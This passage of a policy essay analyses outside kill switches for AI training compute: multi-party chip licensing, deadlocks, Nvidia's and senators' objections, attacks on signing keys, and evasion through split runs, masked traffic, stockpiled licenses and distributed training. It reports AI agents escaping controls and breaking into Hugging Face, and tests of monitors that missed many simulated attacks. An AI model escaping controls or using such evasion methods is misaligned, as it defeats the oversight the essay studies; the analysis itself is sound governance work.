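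Sastry and colleagues hope that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing the data behind it, could replace some of this disclosure. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described cryptographic methods for training models jointly, or for proving that a model's outputs were correct, as too inefficient for the largest training runs.

The holders also need to know they are signing for the run they reviewed. A license looks like a string of random characters. If all five holders relied on one contractor's website to tell them what it meant, an attacker who took over the website could trick them all into signing for the wrong run. Each holder should check the request with its own software.

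The parties could not repeat a full review every day. It would be more practical to review a training run before it starts and again at agreed points, such as after each 10²⁵ operations, and to renew licenses automatically in between.

### Breaking a deadlock

An automatic renewal still needs someone's key, and Ansari lists what to do about an unresponsive signatory as an open question. If a key holder doesn't reply, the chip gets no signature, which has the same effect as a refusal. A holder can't sign licenses in advance if each one has to match a random number that the chip hasn't generated yet, as in Petrie's design. But it could program its HSM to sign routine renewals until someone tells it to stop. Renewals would then continue if the holder didn't respond, but would still fail if the HSM broke.

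Deliberate refusals are harder to deal with. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that every holder sign each regular update that a flexHEG device needs to keep working. If the holders could not agree on an update, a majority could extend the current rules while talks continued. Without this option, a single state could demand concessions in return for its signature. A state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could do the most damage, because it could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign.

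Extensions also shouldn't be too easy to approve. Suppose one signature is enough, and all the holders agree on stricter rules. One state could then secretly extend the old rules for its own data centers, and the chips there could not detect that new rules existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder. But if there are only three holders, any two can still refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

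The paper suggests two other safeguards against secret extensions. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, although a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Each holder's key could also be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. The paper leaves the details of that device to further research.

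Another option is to accept the veto but limit what it affects. Chips used for AI research would stop if the holders could not agree, while chips that serve existing models would fall back on the flexHEG baseline rules. The hardware would have to reliably distinguish the two kinds of work, which the paper describes as very difficult for early versions.

### Ending a suspension

Expiring licenses make it easy for a suspension to last forever. Under three of five, any three holders can keep a run stopped by doing nothing, without ever having to defend the decision. The holders therefore need to agree in advance on how a suspension ends. For example:

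- Any two of the five can pause a run for three days.
- Three can extend the pause to 30 days, if they state in writing what the developer has to fix.
- After 30 days the run resumes, unless four vote to keep it suspended.

This makes a short pause easy and a long one hard. But the chips can't enforce this arrangement by themselves, because they only count signatures. Two refusals would not stop a run that needs three signatures out of five, so the first pause would need a stop order that the provider had agreed to obey. Three holders could also prolong the pause by refusing to sign after the 30 days. To prevent this, the law would have to require them to sign, or their HSMs would have to resume signing automatically unless four holders had voted against resuming.

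Before training resumes, the holders should check that the developer has met the conditions and that the model hasn't changed in the meantime. They can record the last checkpoint's fingerprint and the operation count when the run stops, then compare both when it restarts. A match shows that the developer is resuming from the same point, but it doesn't rule out that someone trained a copy elsewhere.

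Outsiders may also doubt that the suspension took effect, since any three holders could announce one and secretly keep signing licenses. Proving that a holder has approved nothing is harder than proving an approval, which only requires a signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that such proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the holder's key. A holder with an undeclared backup of the key could still sign in secret, so inspectors would also need to check the site's electricity use.

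## The case against any outside switch

Critics of the arrangements described so far reject the idea that someone outside the provider should be able to stop a training run, but they disagree with one another. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, objects to any switch in the chip. US Senator John Kennedy wants every advanced model to have a switch controlled by the company that owns the model. Senator Rand Paul doesn't want Congress to require a switch until it understands the technology better. Several European politicians object mainly to American control of a switch.

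### Nvidia's objection to switches in chips

In May 2025 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. It would make chip makers add tracking technology and leaves room for remote switches later, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published the company's answer that August. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". (A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.)

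Reber starts from the principle that engineers should layer several safeguards, so that no single weakness can shut a system down. A built-in switch adds such a weakness. Its designers intend it for one authority, but an attacker who finds a flaw in it could use it too, and the chip's owner can't remove it. Nvidia's processors also run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and supercomputers, so an attack could do harm well beyond AI companies.

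His precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted its users' communications but gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found flaws that would have let attackers tamper with it, and users lost confidence in it.

The comparison with a license check is imperfect because the Clipper Chip gave the government a way to read people's messages, whereas a license lets an authority stop a chip without seeing any data. But in either case, a flaw in millions of chips is hard to repair, and customers may lose trust even if nobody misuses the mechanism.

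Parts of Nvidia's argument don't apply to the proposals for AI training. Reber attacks controls that work without the user's knowledge, but the licensing that Petrie proposes is public, and the chip's owner passes on every request. A licensing rule could also exempt game consoles and casino machines by covering only data-center chips, though scientific supercomputers would be harder to exempt. Reber's argument is stronger when he compares a switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake, because knowing about the remote doesn't make the driver any better off.

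The objection that the issuer is a single point of failure is harder to answer. Chips that fail closed would all halt if the issuer stopped working for long enough, and sharing the signing power makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Instead of a switch, Nvidia offers monitoring and diagnostic software that runs with the customer's consent. This software helps owners protect their machines, but it can't stop an owner who wants to continue training. Reber says only that governments have "many tools" for protecting the public. His statement is about hardware, and in it he doesn't object to ordering a provider to stop a run or to having someone other than the provider hold the encryption keys. Nvidia's own confidential computing makes such keys more useful.

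### China and the H20 chip

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose switches. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (TRT World, 2025). It asked Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" to Chinese users. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

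Neither statement settles the matter, because the regulator relied on unnamed experts and Nvidia had sales to protect. Ansari's survey of published work found no working prototype of a hardware off-switch as of April 2026. This favours Nvidia, but such a survey would not reveal a secret switch. A chip maker that has built no switch will struggle to prove that to a suspicious customer.

Within two weeks Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The Trump administration had only recently reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China, so Nvidia risked losing a market it had just regained, partly because of a suspected switch whose existence it denied. If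 US law openly required a switch, Nvidia would probably lose more sales.

The security argument can still be right despite this interest, but the interest weakens Petrie's hope that chip makers would accept licensing in return for access to customers whom export rules now exclude. Those customers may refuse to buy a chip that a US authority can stop. If they bought unlicensed chips from other makers instead, the authority would also lose some of the control that licensing was meant to provide.

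### Kennedy and Paul in the Senate

On September 16, 2026, Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. The bill would require any company that sells an advanced AI model in the United States to have a way to shut it down. According to Anews, Kennedy warned that a model able to improve itself might, in the worst case, escape human control.

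Kennedy wants the law to require a kill switch, but his bill leaves the decision to use it with the company. He opposes outside switches, and FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch."

Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked the bill by objecting to it. He argued that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy thought another study would only add delay. The next day Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow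 Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy told Fox News that his party did not want to regulate AI. Eight days after Paul's objection, Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name, ITPro reports.

Hearings would address Paul's complaint about procedure, and a narrower definition would address much of his complaint about scope. A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in compute to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Few medical programs would qualify, but one built on a qualifying model would still stop working if someone shut that model down. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that companies could lose working processes overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper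 Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

These are serious objections to switching off a finished model, but they are much weaker against suspending a training run. Suspending training doesn't affect existing products unless the switch stops every kind of work on the chips. Kennedy's bill, as he describes it, is about models on sale, so his exchange with Paul has little bearing on who should control training.

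Lawmakers can support a kill switch without supporting a pause in training. On October 8, 2026, Representatives Brett Guthrie, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, both backed a required switch but rejected slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie argued that China would not stop and that a global pause would be hard to enforce. His argument applies to slowing AI in general. It's weaker when a single training run has gone wrong, because a country gains little by finishing a model it can't control.

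### Foreign customers and the "magic button"

European criticism grew after June 2026, when a US order barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models and the company suspended access worldwide. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the US "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. His colleague Aura Salla said Europe should not build on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Technology executives in Asia used the disruption to promote their own products.

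On July 16 the US State Department sent its diplomats a cable on how to reply, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*. The department told them to say that "There is no government 'magic button'" and that pausing narrow uses of a technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, is not a kill switch. It also told them to oppose foreign rules that favour local technology and to present American AI infrastructure as something the buyer would own ("It's yours").

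The State Department is right in a literal sense, because officials had no device that turned off Anthropic's models. They issued a legal order, and Anthropic cut off all its customers because it couldn't check their nationality in real time, as Tom's Hardware explains. But a customer in Paris still lost access. The cable's promise of ownership would also be harder to believe if American chips needed a license from the US government. The State Department's sales pitch therefore depends on the US not adopting the hardware controls that some American researchers propose.

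Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety reasons for the June order, but he thought the cable would persuade few people because the administration has used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as rivals. European partners fear that the administration could use their dependence on American AI in the same way.

### Objections to a switch and to its holder

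Grudler and Salla complain about a switch that a foreign government controls. They could consistently support one that Europe controlled. Nvidia's objection to switches in chips, by contrast, would apply whoever held the keys. One way to separate the two kinds of objection is to ask whether handing the switch to a different outsider would help:

| Objection | Would a different outside holder help? |
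|---|---|
| One flaw could disable every licensed chip | No. Sharing the keys doesn't repair the chip |
| The owner can't remove a switch built into the hardware | No, but orders to providers avoid the problem |
| A government might stop a run for political reasons | Partly, if several independent holders had to agree |
| A foreign state could cut off its customers | Yes, if the customers' own government could license their chips |
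| Rival countries would continue training | Only if they accepted controls too |

If European governments could license their own customers' chips, though, the US could no longer suspend a run that they wanted to continue.

Kennedy's objection applies to every government, including his own, but it doesn't rule out other outsiders, such as an independent auditor or a customer with its own encryption key. None of these critics has made a complete case against every outside switch. The closest is a combination of Nvidia's point about single failures and the danger of capture that Sastry and colleagues describe. Any switch that can stop a company against its will is valuable to whoever takes it over, so the safest course may be to leave the power to suspend access with the many companies that already have it.

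### The developer's own emergency stop

A stop that the developer operates does not let an outside party suspend access to training compute. Kennedy would require a developer-operated stop, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled switches for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

OpenAI rebuilt its emergency procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In September 2026 OpenAI said its goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures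 for severe issues", which presumably would not require staff to act.

The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default, much as a fail-closed chip does. It is also faster than most outside methods. In the earlier example of a withdrawn encryption key, the run continued for 65 minutes, and a chip with a week's allowance could keep running for days. A developer can also tell its jobs apart, whereas a provider may have to stop the customer's whole account. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft business, lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

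An emergency stop is useful only if someone notices the problem. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but attacks are easier to detect in hindsight, and the claim implies that the company's earlier system gave no such warning.

Anthropic published less flattering results from a test of its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. Anthropic's headline figure of 50% therefore seems to count any attack that the monitor caught at least once. Averaged over all the trials, the success rate would be between 23% and 47%. The research nonprofit METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which have been fixed. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder,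 calls a kill switch "not enough" and wants companies to focus on continuous automated monitoring, but judging by these results, monitoring needs at least as much work as the switch.

Monitors of this kind also look for misbehaviour by agents, so they might not warn a developer that a training run was producing a model with dangerous abilities it had not yet used.

### Whether a company would stop its own work

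Even a perfect alarm helps only if the developer is willing to act on it, and stopping a run costs money and delays the developer while competitors continue. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $50 million. Continuing carries a 1% chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $2 billion. The expected cost of continuing is $20 million for the developer but $200 million for everyone together. A developer that considered only its own finances would continue, although a pause would be better overall.

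Several members of Congress distrust voluntary restraint for similar reasons. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), Representative Greg Casar objects to letting "a few billionaires" develop a technology they admit is dangerous, and Representative Lori Trahan says her FRONTIER Act does not rely on a voluntary system. The bill would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

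Companies have reasons to stop training. An accident could ruin their reputation or bring new laws, and OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026 (see the section on long training runs). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. This gives developers a good commercial reason to build a way to shut systems down, but a weaker reason to use it on a valuable training run when the evidence of danger is uncertain.

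Defenders of developer-held stops can reply that an outsider's incentives are distorted too. A regulator would take much of the blame for an accident but pay none of the $50 million for a needless pause, so it might stop too many runs. But if a needless pause costs tens of millions of dollars and failing to make a needed one could cost billions, an outsider who stops runs too often may still do less damage than a developer who stops them too rarely. The comparison changes if the outsider is a rival or a hostile state.

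The AI Kill Switch Act is an attempt to combine the two approaches. The developer would build and operate the stop, but the Department of Homeland Security could order the developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. This adds no new switch to the chip, so it avoids most of Nvidia's security objection. It doesn't satisfy Kennedy, since a government would still make the decision. It also relies on the developer to carry out the order, the same problem a government faces when a company trains on its own chips.

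## Whether the switch can be attacked or avoided

An outside switch can fail by stopping computing that should continue, which is a false stop, or by letting computing continue when it should stop. A stolen signing key can cause either failure, depending on the design. A thief can halt an honest developer's run if the key signs suspension orders, or keep a forbidden run going if it signs chip licenses.

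| Arrangement | How someone could cause a false stop | How a run could continue anyway | Damage that is hardest to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider suspension | Forge an order or bribe an employee | The provider stalls, or the developer moves to other chips | The provider has rented the chips to someone else |
| Outside encryption keys | Disable or destroy the key | Machines still hold data keys, or the developer has a readable copy | Nobody can ever read the checkpoints, if every copy of the key is gone |
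| Chip licenses from one issuer | Cut off the issuer or destroy its signing key | A thief signs licenses, or the developer uses unlicensed chips | The chips never run again, if every copy of the signing key is gone |
| Chip licenses from several holders | Persuade or force enough holders to refuse | Enough holders sign under pressure, or the developer uses unlicensed chips | The chips never run again, if too many holders lose their keys |

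Provider suspension is probably the easiest method to attack, but it is also the easiest to repair. A provider can restart a wrongly stopped job within hours and accept a new order-signing key the same day, whereas nobody can replace a key that the factory wired into a chip.

### Stolen signing keys

Petrie lists three attacks on the system that issues chip licenses: stealing the signing key, destroying it and cutting the network. Theft is the most useful to someone who wants to avoid a suspension.

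Keeping the key in a hardware security module (HSM), as Petrie recommends, prevents a thief from copying it, but someone who takes over the computer attached to the HSM can still use it to sign. The authority could set the HSM to cap the number of signatures it produces each day. The cap would have to be high enough for emergencies such as a power cut, after which thousands of chips whose owners follow the rules need new licenses at the same time.

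Petrie also suggests a separate key for each batch of chips, so that one theft unlocks only one batch. The benefit depends on how the chips in each batch are distributed. Suppose a million chips use 20 keys, each covering 50,000 chips. If one developer buys a whole batch, a single stolen key still unlocks enough chips for a 30,000-chip training run. If the chip maker mixes the batches so that every 30,000-chip cluster has 1,500 chips from each, a stolen key unlocks only 5% of any cluster.

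If the authority loses a key instead, mixing leaves every cluster with 1,500 unusable chips, and every training run stalls until the operator works around them. The authority also has to guard 20 keys, and keeping them all in the same HSM would remove most of the benefit.

### Destroyed keys and cut networks

The backups that Petrie recommends against destruction each need their own guards, and the authority must also protect whatever decrypts them.

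An attacker who destroyed every copy of an encryption key held by an outside party would make the stored checkpoints unreadable, though the chips would still work. A developer could protect itself by keeping another copy of its checkpoints under a different key. But if the outside party is a regulator, the developer could also use that copy to get around a suspension.

Licenses that last for days keep chips running through a short network cut, but they also make a suspension slower. For longer cuts, Petrie suggests that owners exchange nonces and licenses with the issuer by satellite or by carrying storage devices. This is practical even for a large cluster. With 10,000 security blocks on each of 30,000 chips, the nonces take up about 5 gigabytes and the returned signatures take up about 19 gigabytes, if each signature is 64 bytes. A satellite link of 100 megabits per second could carry both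 in about half an hour.

Long licenses don't help if the attacker can also cut the power, because a restart erases the allowance on Petrie's chips. An attacker who cut the network and then the power could halt an entire site until someone delivered new licenses.

A power cut across a region could cause a long false stop without any network attack. Suppose the issuer has just enough capacity to renew each block's license twice a day. If every chip restarted at once, relicensing them all would take 12 hours. The issuer could buy much more signing capacity than it normally needs, but a thief who broke into the system could then use that capacity too.

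### Insiders, forged orders and coercion

Petrie lists attacks on keys and networks, and leaves it to the authority to settle who decides. Arrangements that rely on people have other weaknesses.

**A corrupt insider** can misuse access they already have. A provider's engineer can stop a customer's job, an administrator can disable an encryption key, and a licensing official can sign a license for a suspended developer. Dual control, which requires two people to approve an action, makes each of these harder. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve enforcement actions when a monitoring system can also carry them out. Dual control slows the response to an emergency, since two authorized people have to be awake and reachable. The authority could also require a week's wait before a key is destroyed, so that colleagues have time to object. Destroying a key is never urgent if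 someone can disable it first. An AI system able to act on its own infrastructure could misuse the same access, which is a further reason to keep the switch outside that infrastructure.

**Forged orders** are mainly a risk when a provider carries out the suspension. The signature and phone checks described earlier make forgery difficult, but an attacker could still resend a genuine order that the regulator has since lifted. Each order therefore needs a number, an expiry date and the name of the job. Orders to resume need the same checks, because a forged one would restart a suspended run. These checks take time, and a provider may reject a genuine order because of a clerical mistake.

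**Coercion** is harder to defend against, because a signature made under threat is as valid as any other. Criminals might threaten a key holder's family, while a government could use a secret court order. If the holders are in several countries, no single government can force a full set of signatures, but every decision takes longer. Holders can also be coerced into refusing to sign. Cryptography can't prevent that, so the only protection is to have enough other holders.

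### Chips the switch does not reach

A developer can also leave the switch alone and train on chips that it doesn't control.

Older chips are plentiful, so even a nearly complete system of licenses could leave enough of them for a large illegal training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models illegal training at many small sites and finds that the best chip to buy is often the A100, a predecessor of Nvidia's H100 that is cheap and has a lot of memory for its speed. One configuration in the paper uses 31,250 A100s to match the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Those chips make up about 0.06% of the computing power of the world's AI chips, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s).

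**Self-owned clusters** have no outside provider that could be told to suspend access, and they produce no customer billing records. Ansari notes that controls on cloud access do not cover them at all. A regulator would need a registry of chip owners and inspectors to check it.

**Moving abroad** can be quick if chips are available there. A developer could copy a 14-terabyte checkpoint to another country in just over three hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Finding tens of thousands of free chips would probably take much longer.

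A license check still works on a chip smuggled abroad if the authority knows the chip has moved. Ansari describes a method by Brass and Aarne for checking a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Brass and Aarne estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years.

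A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but can't seem nearer unless someone has copied its key. The weakness is that if chips shut down when nobody can confirm their location, an attacker could cause a false stop just by slowing their network traffic.

**Stockpiled licenses** are a risk with Petrie's security blocks too. A real power cut erases a block's allowance, so an owner could falsely report power cuts, collect replacement licenses and build up months of permission. Capping each block's allowance at, say, seven days would prevent this.

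### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

Rules on training usually apply above a threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations for one model. Compute structuring means dividing up a run so that each part stays below it, much as money launderers divide a large deposit into small ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three methods:

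- **In sequence.** A developer that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations runs four jobs of 3 × 10²⁵, one after another, at four providers. Each job starts from the checkpoint that the previous one saved.
- **In parallel.** The four jobs run at the same time under different accounts and regularly combine what they have learned.
- **Masking.** The developer adds false internet traffic or unusual memory use, so that training looks like a weather simulation or a service answering users.

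The simplest way to split a training run is into jobs that run one after another, because the training method hardly changes. Ansari cites a RAND analysis which found that the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, could in theory have been trained in 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that the same approach works against limits on individual chips.

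Seferis and Fist propose that providers look for split runs as follows:

1. The provider records how many operations each job could perform, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers.
2. If all three exceed set limits, the provider marks the job as training. If only some do, it marks the job as potential training. For the number of operations they suggest a limit of 10²⁴, a hundredth of the legal threshold, so that the pieces of a split run still count.
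3. The system adds up a customer's marked jobs that follow one another. It also adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. If the total number of operations or the combined speed is too high, an inspector investigates.

The speed limit catches a developer who tries to hide a training run by splitting it into many short jobs. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that an undetected frontier run would take at least three years, by which time they expect the model to be out of date. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 1,000 H100s at full speed. Many customers who aren't training frontier models rent that many chips, so inspectors would get many false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept this because they think missing a dangerous run would be worse.

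One argument against masking is that a developer can add false activity but can't remove the computing that training needs. This is convincing for the number of operations, but less so for bandwidth, because newer training methods need much less of it.

The proposal also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers verify customers' identities and share their records with each other or a regulator. Providers do this only partly today. The calculation covers one customer at a time, so a developer with several convincing shell companies could escape it. Privately matching customer lists, as Heim and Egan suggested, would help only if the same name appeared on each list.

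Developers could also avoid the switch by splitting a training run into very small jobs. A single server with eight H100s can perform at most about 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations in a month, 2% of the suggested limit. It is also far too slow to reach the speed limit, and a one-server job exchanges no data between servers. The provider would therefore class the job as something other than training, and the system would never add it to the others. Seferis and Fist expect each piece of a frontier run to be large, but that depends on how well training works when it is split into many small jobs.

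### Training across distant sites

Companies already train some frontier models in more than one data center, usually because no one place has enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. A government can still order the company in charge to stop, though it may have to deal with several sites, grids or countries.

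Evasion would rely on DiLoCo, a training method that needs far less communication between sites than ordinary training. Each site trains a full copy of the model on different data for, say, 100 steps. The sites then send each other their changes, average them and start again from the result, so they communicate once instead of 100 times. They can also compress what they send. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, computers on different continents worked independently for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

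Spreading a training run over many sites also weakens a partial stop. In an ordinary cluster, halting a few chips stalls the rest, but a run spread over many sites can lose one and continue. With Google's Decoupled DiLoCo (2026), the run loses only the failed site's latest contribution, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Google's researchers used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Agora* (2026) describes a run over the internet that anyone could join, and lists an outage at a compute provider as one reason many machines might leave at once. A suspension would affect such a run in much the same way.

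Training methods that need less communication make the data exchanges in step 3 harder to spot. Suppose ordinary training exchanges 200 gigabytes of model updates 100,000 times, for a total of 20 petabytes. That would exceed a limit of 20 terabytes 1,000 times over. But Rahman models sites that exchange updates every 19 steps and compress them 150-fold, which would reduce the total to about 7 terabytes, below the limit. The regulator could lower the limit, but would then investigate more customers who were only copying files between clouds. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the pieces of a run need almost no communication.

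Published runs of this kind are still small. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. The compute used in such runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold at the frontier. If both trends held, internet-trained models would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen before 2030 because small developers and volunteers can't gather enough chips. The largest published DiLoCo-based run that Rahman found in May 2026, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of 10²⁶.

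A rich developer or a government wouldn't need volunteers, because it could buy the chips. Rahman estimates the cost of doing so under the strictest proposed rule, which would register every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents. He assumes ordinary internet connections and up to two years of training:

- 10²⁴ operations would take two sites and $1.6 million of hardware.
- 10²⁵ operations would take 34 sites and $31 million.
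- 10²⁶ operations would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

These figures count operations, adjusted for the inefficiency of distant sites, but they don't measure the quality of the model. Small sites have little memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion project would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in one place with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about what GPT-4 used. That estimate doesn't support his conclusion that such projects could match current frontier models.

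The estimates for large projects are also uncertain. Rahman based his efficiency figures mainly on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times as many copies. His finding that a few dozen small sites could pass 10²⁵ operations is much more reliable than his figures for projects beyond 10²⁶ operations.

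Strict rules can also give evaders more time. Very long training runs are normally wasteful, because a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months at current rates of progress. If a treaty slowed progress as much as he assumes, that limit would rise to about two years. This weakens Seferis and Fist's assumption that developers won't wait longer than 18 months.

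Large projects are difficult to keep secret, however. Suppose that each site has a 0.1% chance per year of exposure by an employee, neighbor or inspector. Over two years, the chance that at least one site is exposed is about 7% for a project with 34 sites, while exposure is almost certain for a project with 4,706.

Rahman therefore recommends rewards for whistleblowers, surprise inspections and a registry of chips. The registry is especially effective because spreading out a run requires more chips. He would also limit the memory at an unregistered site, which restricts the size of the model. He has little hope for limiting internet speed or monitoring traffic, because each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, well below the average American download speed of 310, and could disguise its traffic as ordinary use.

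License checks work the same way however far apart the chips are, so spreading out a training run doesn't avoid them. Without licenses, a fully peer-to-peer run would be the hardest to stop, because no single company or server would control it. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem, though they found no fully decentralized training system as of July 2025.

### What a determined state could do

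A state could defeat several of these controls with its domestic legal powers alone. It could forbid providers from obeying foreign orders, force any key holder on its territory to sign or to withhold a signature, and keep inspectors out. It could also train at military sites, where secrecy laws and loyal staff would make whistleblowing less likely. Baker and colleagues accept that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

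States could also attack from outside. An intelligence agency might bribe an insider, break into a licensing office or cut its network links. A state that hosts a chip's designer or factory could have someone insert a hidden flaw in it before it is sold.

Even a state would find it hard to forge a license that needed signatures from several rival governments, or to hide a data center that uses hundreds of megawatts. It could spread the training across many small sites instead, but it would probably get a worse model for the same money.

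A company could try most of the cheaper methods, such as shell accounts, split jobs, old chips, false claims of power cuts and a move abroad. Identity checks, shared provider records and location checks would make detection more likely, though they wouldn't make these methods impossible. That may be enough to deter a company, because it has executives whom a court can punish, employees who might report it and customers it could lose. Detecting a state's violation is useful only if other governments are willing and able to respond before the training run is finished.

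## How long training runs change the design

A training run that lasts for months gives an authority time to act, but it also leaves more time for the permission system to fail. The system's designers must decide how often a run needs permission, what the developer will lose if a run is stopped, and what the developer may do during a suspension.

### How often large runs already stop

Developers rarely publish how long their frontier runs last. The best-known record covers Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware failures caused 78% of them. The cluster still spent over 90% of its time on useful training because software restarted the job automatically. ByteDance later achieved 97% over three months on 9,600 chips.

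*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives a newer rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, for a job on about 32,000 chips. If each server holds eight chips, the job stopped about every 2.6 hours. The equivalent rate for Meta's Llama 3 was 3.8. Servers therefore seem to have become more reliable, but clusters have grown faster than reliability has improved. At the newer rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes.

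A 90-day run on that cluster would stop about 2,600 times even if no regulator intervened. One more stop, ordered by a regulator, would make almost no difference if training could resume straight away.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint takes time, and so does redoing the work lost in a failure. Frequent saves increase the first cost and reduce the second. A standard rule, often called Young's formula, gives the interval that minimises the total:

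interval = √(2 × write time × mean time between failures)

Suppose that each save halts training for one minute and failures come every three hours on average. The formula gives √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving then takes one minute in every 19, which is 5.3% of the time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys about 9.5 minutes of work every 180 minutes, which is another 5.3%. (The formula ignores the time it takes to restart the job.)

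The total loss of 10.5% is well above the 3 to 5% that the 32,000-chip job lost, so that job's operators probably halted training for much less than a minute per save. If each save halted training for five seconds, the best interval would be about five and a half minutes and the total loss about 3%.

Larger clusters need fast saves even more because they fail more often. If failures came every 50 minutes and each save still took a minute, the best interval between saves would be 10 minutes and the run would lose 20% of its time. Storage can limit how fast a cluster saves. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips, warns that performance can drop sharply when an operator adds chips without adding enough storage capacity.

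A developer that saves this often has already done most of what an outside party needs for a reversible stop.

### What a suspension costs

If a cluster has 100,000 chips and each costs $2 an hour, the whole cluster costs $200,000 an hour, even when the chips are idle.

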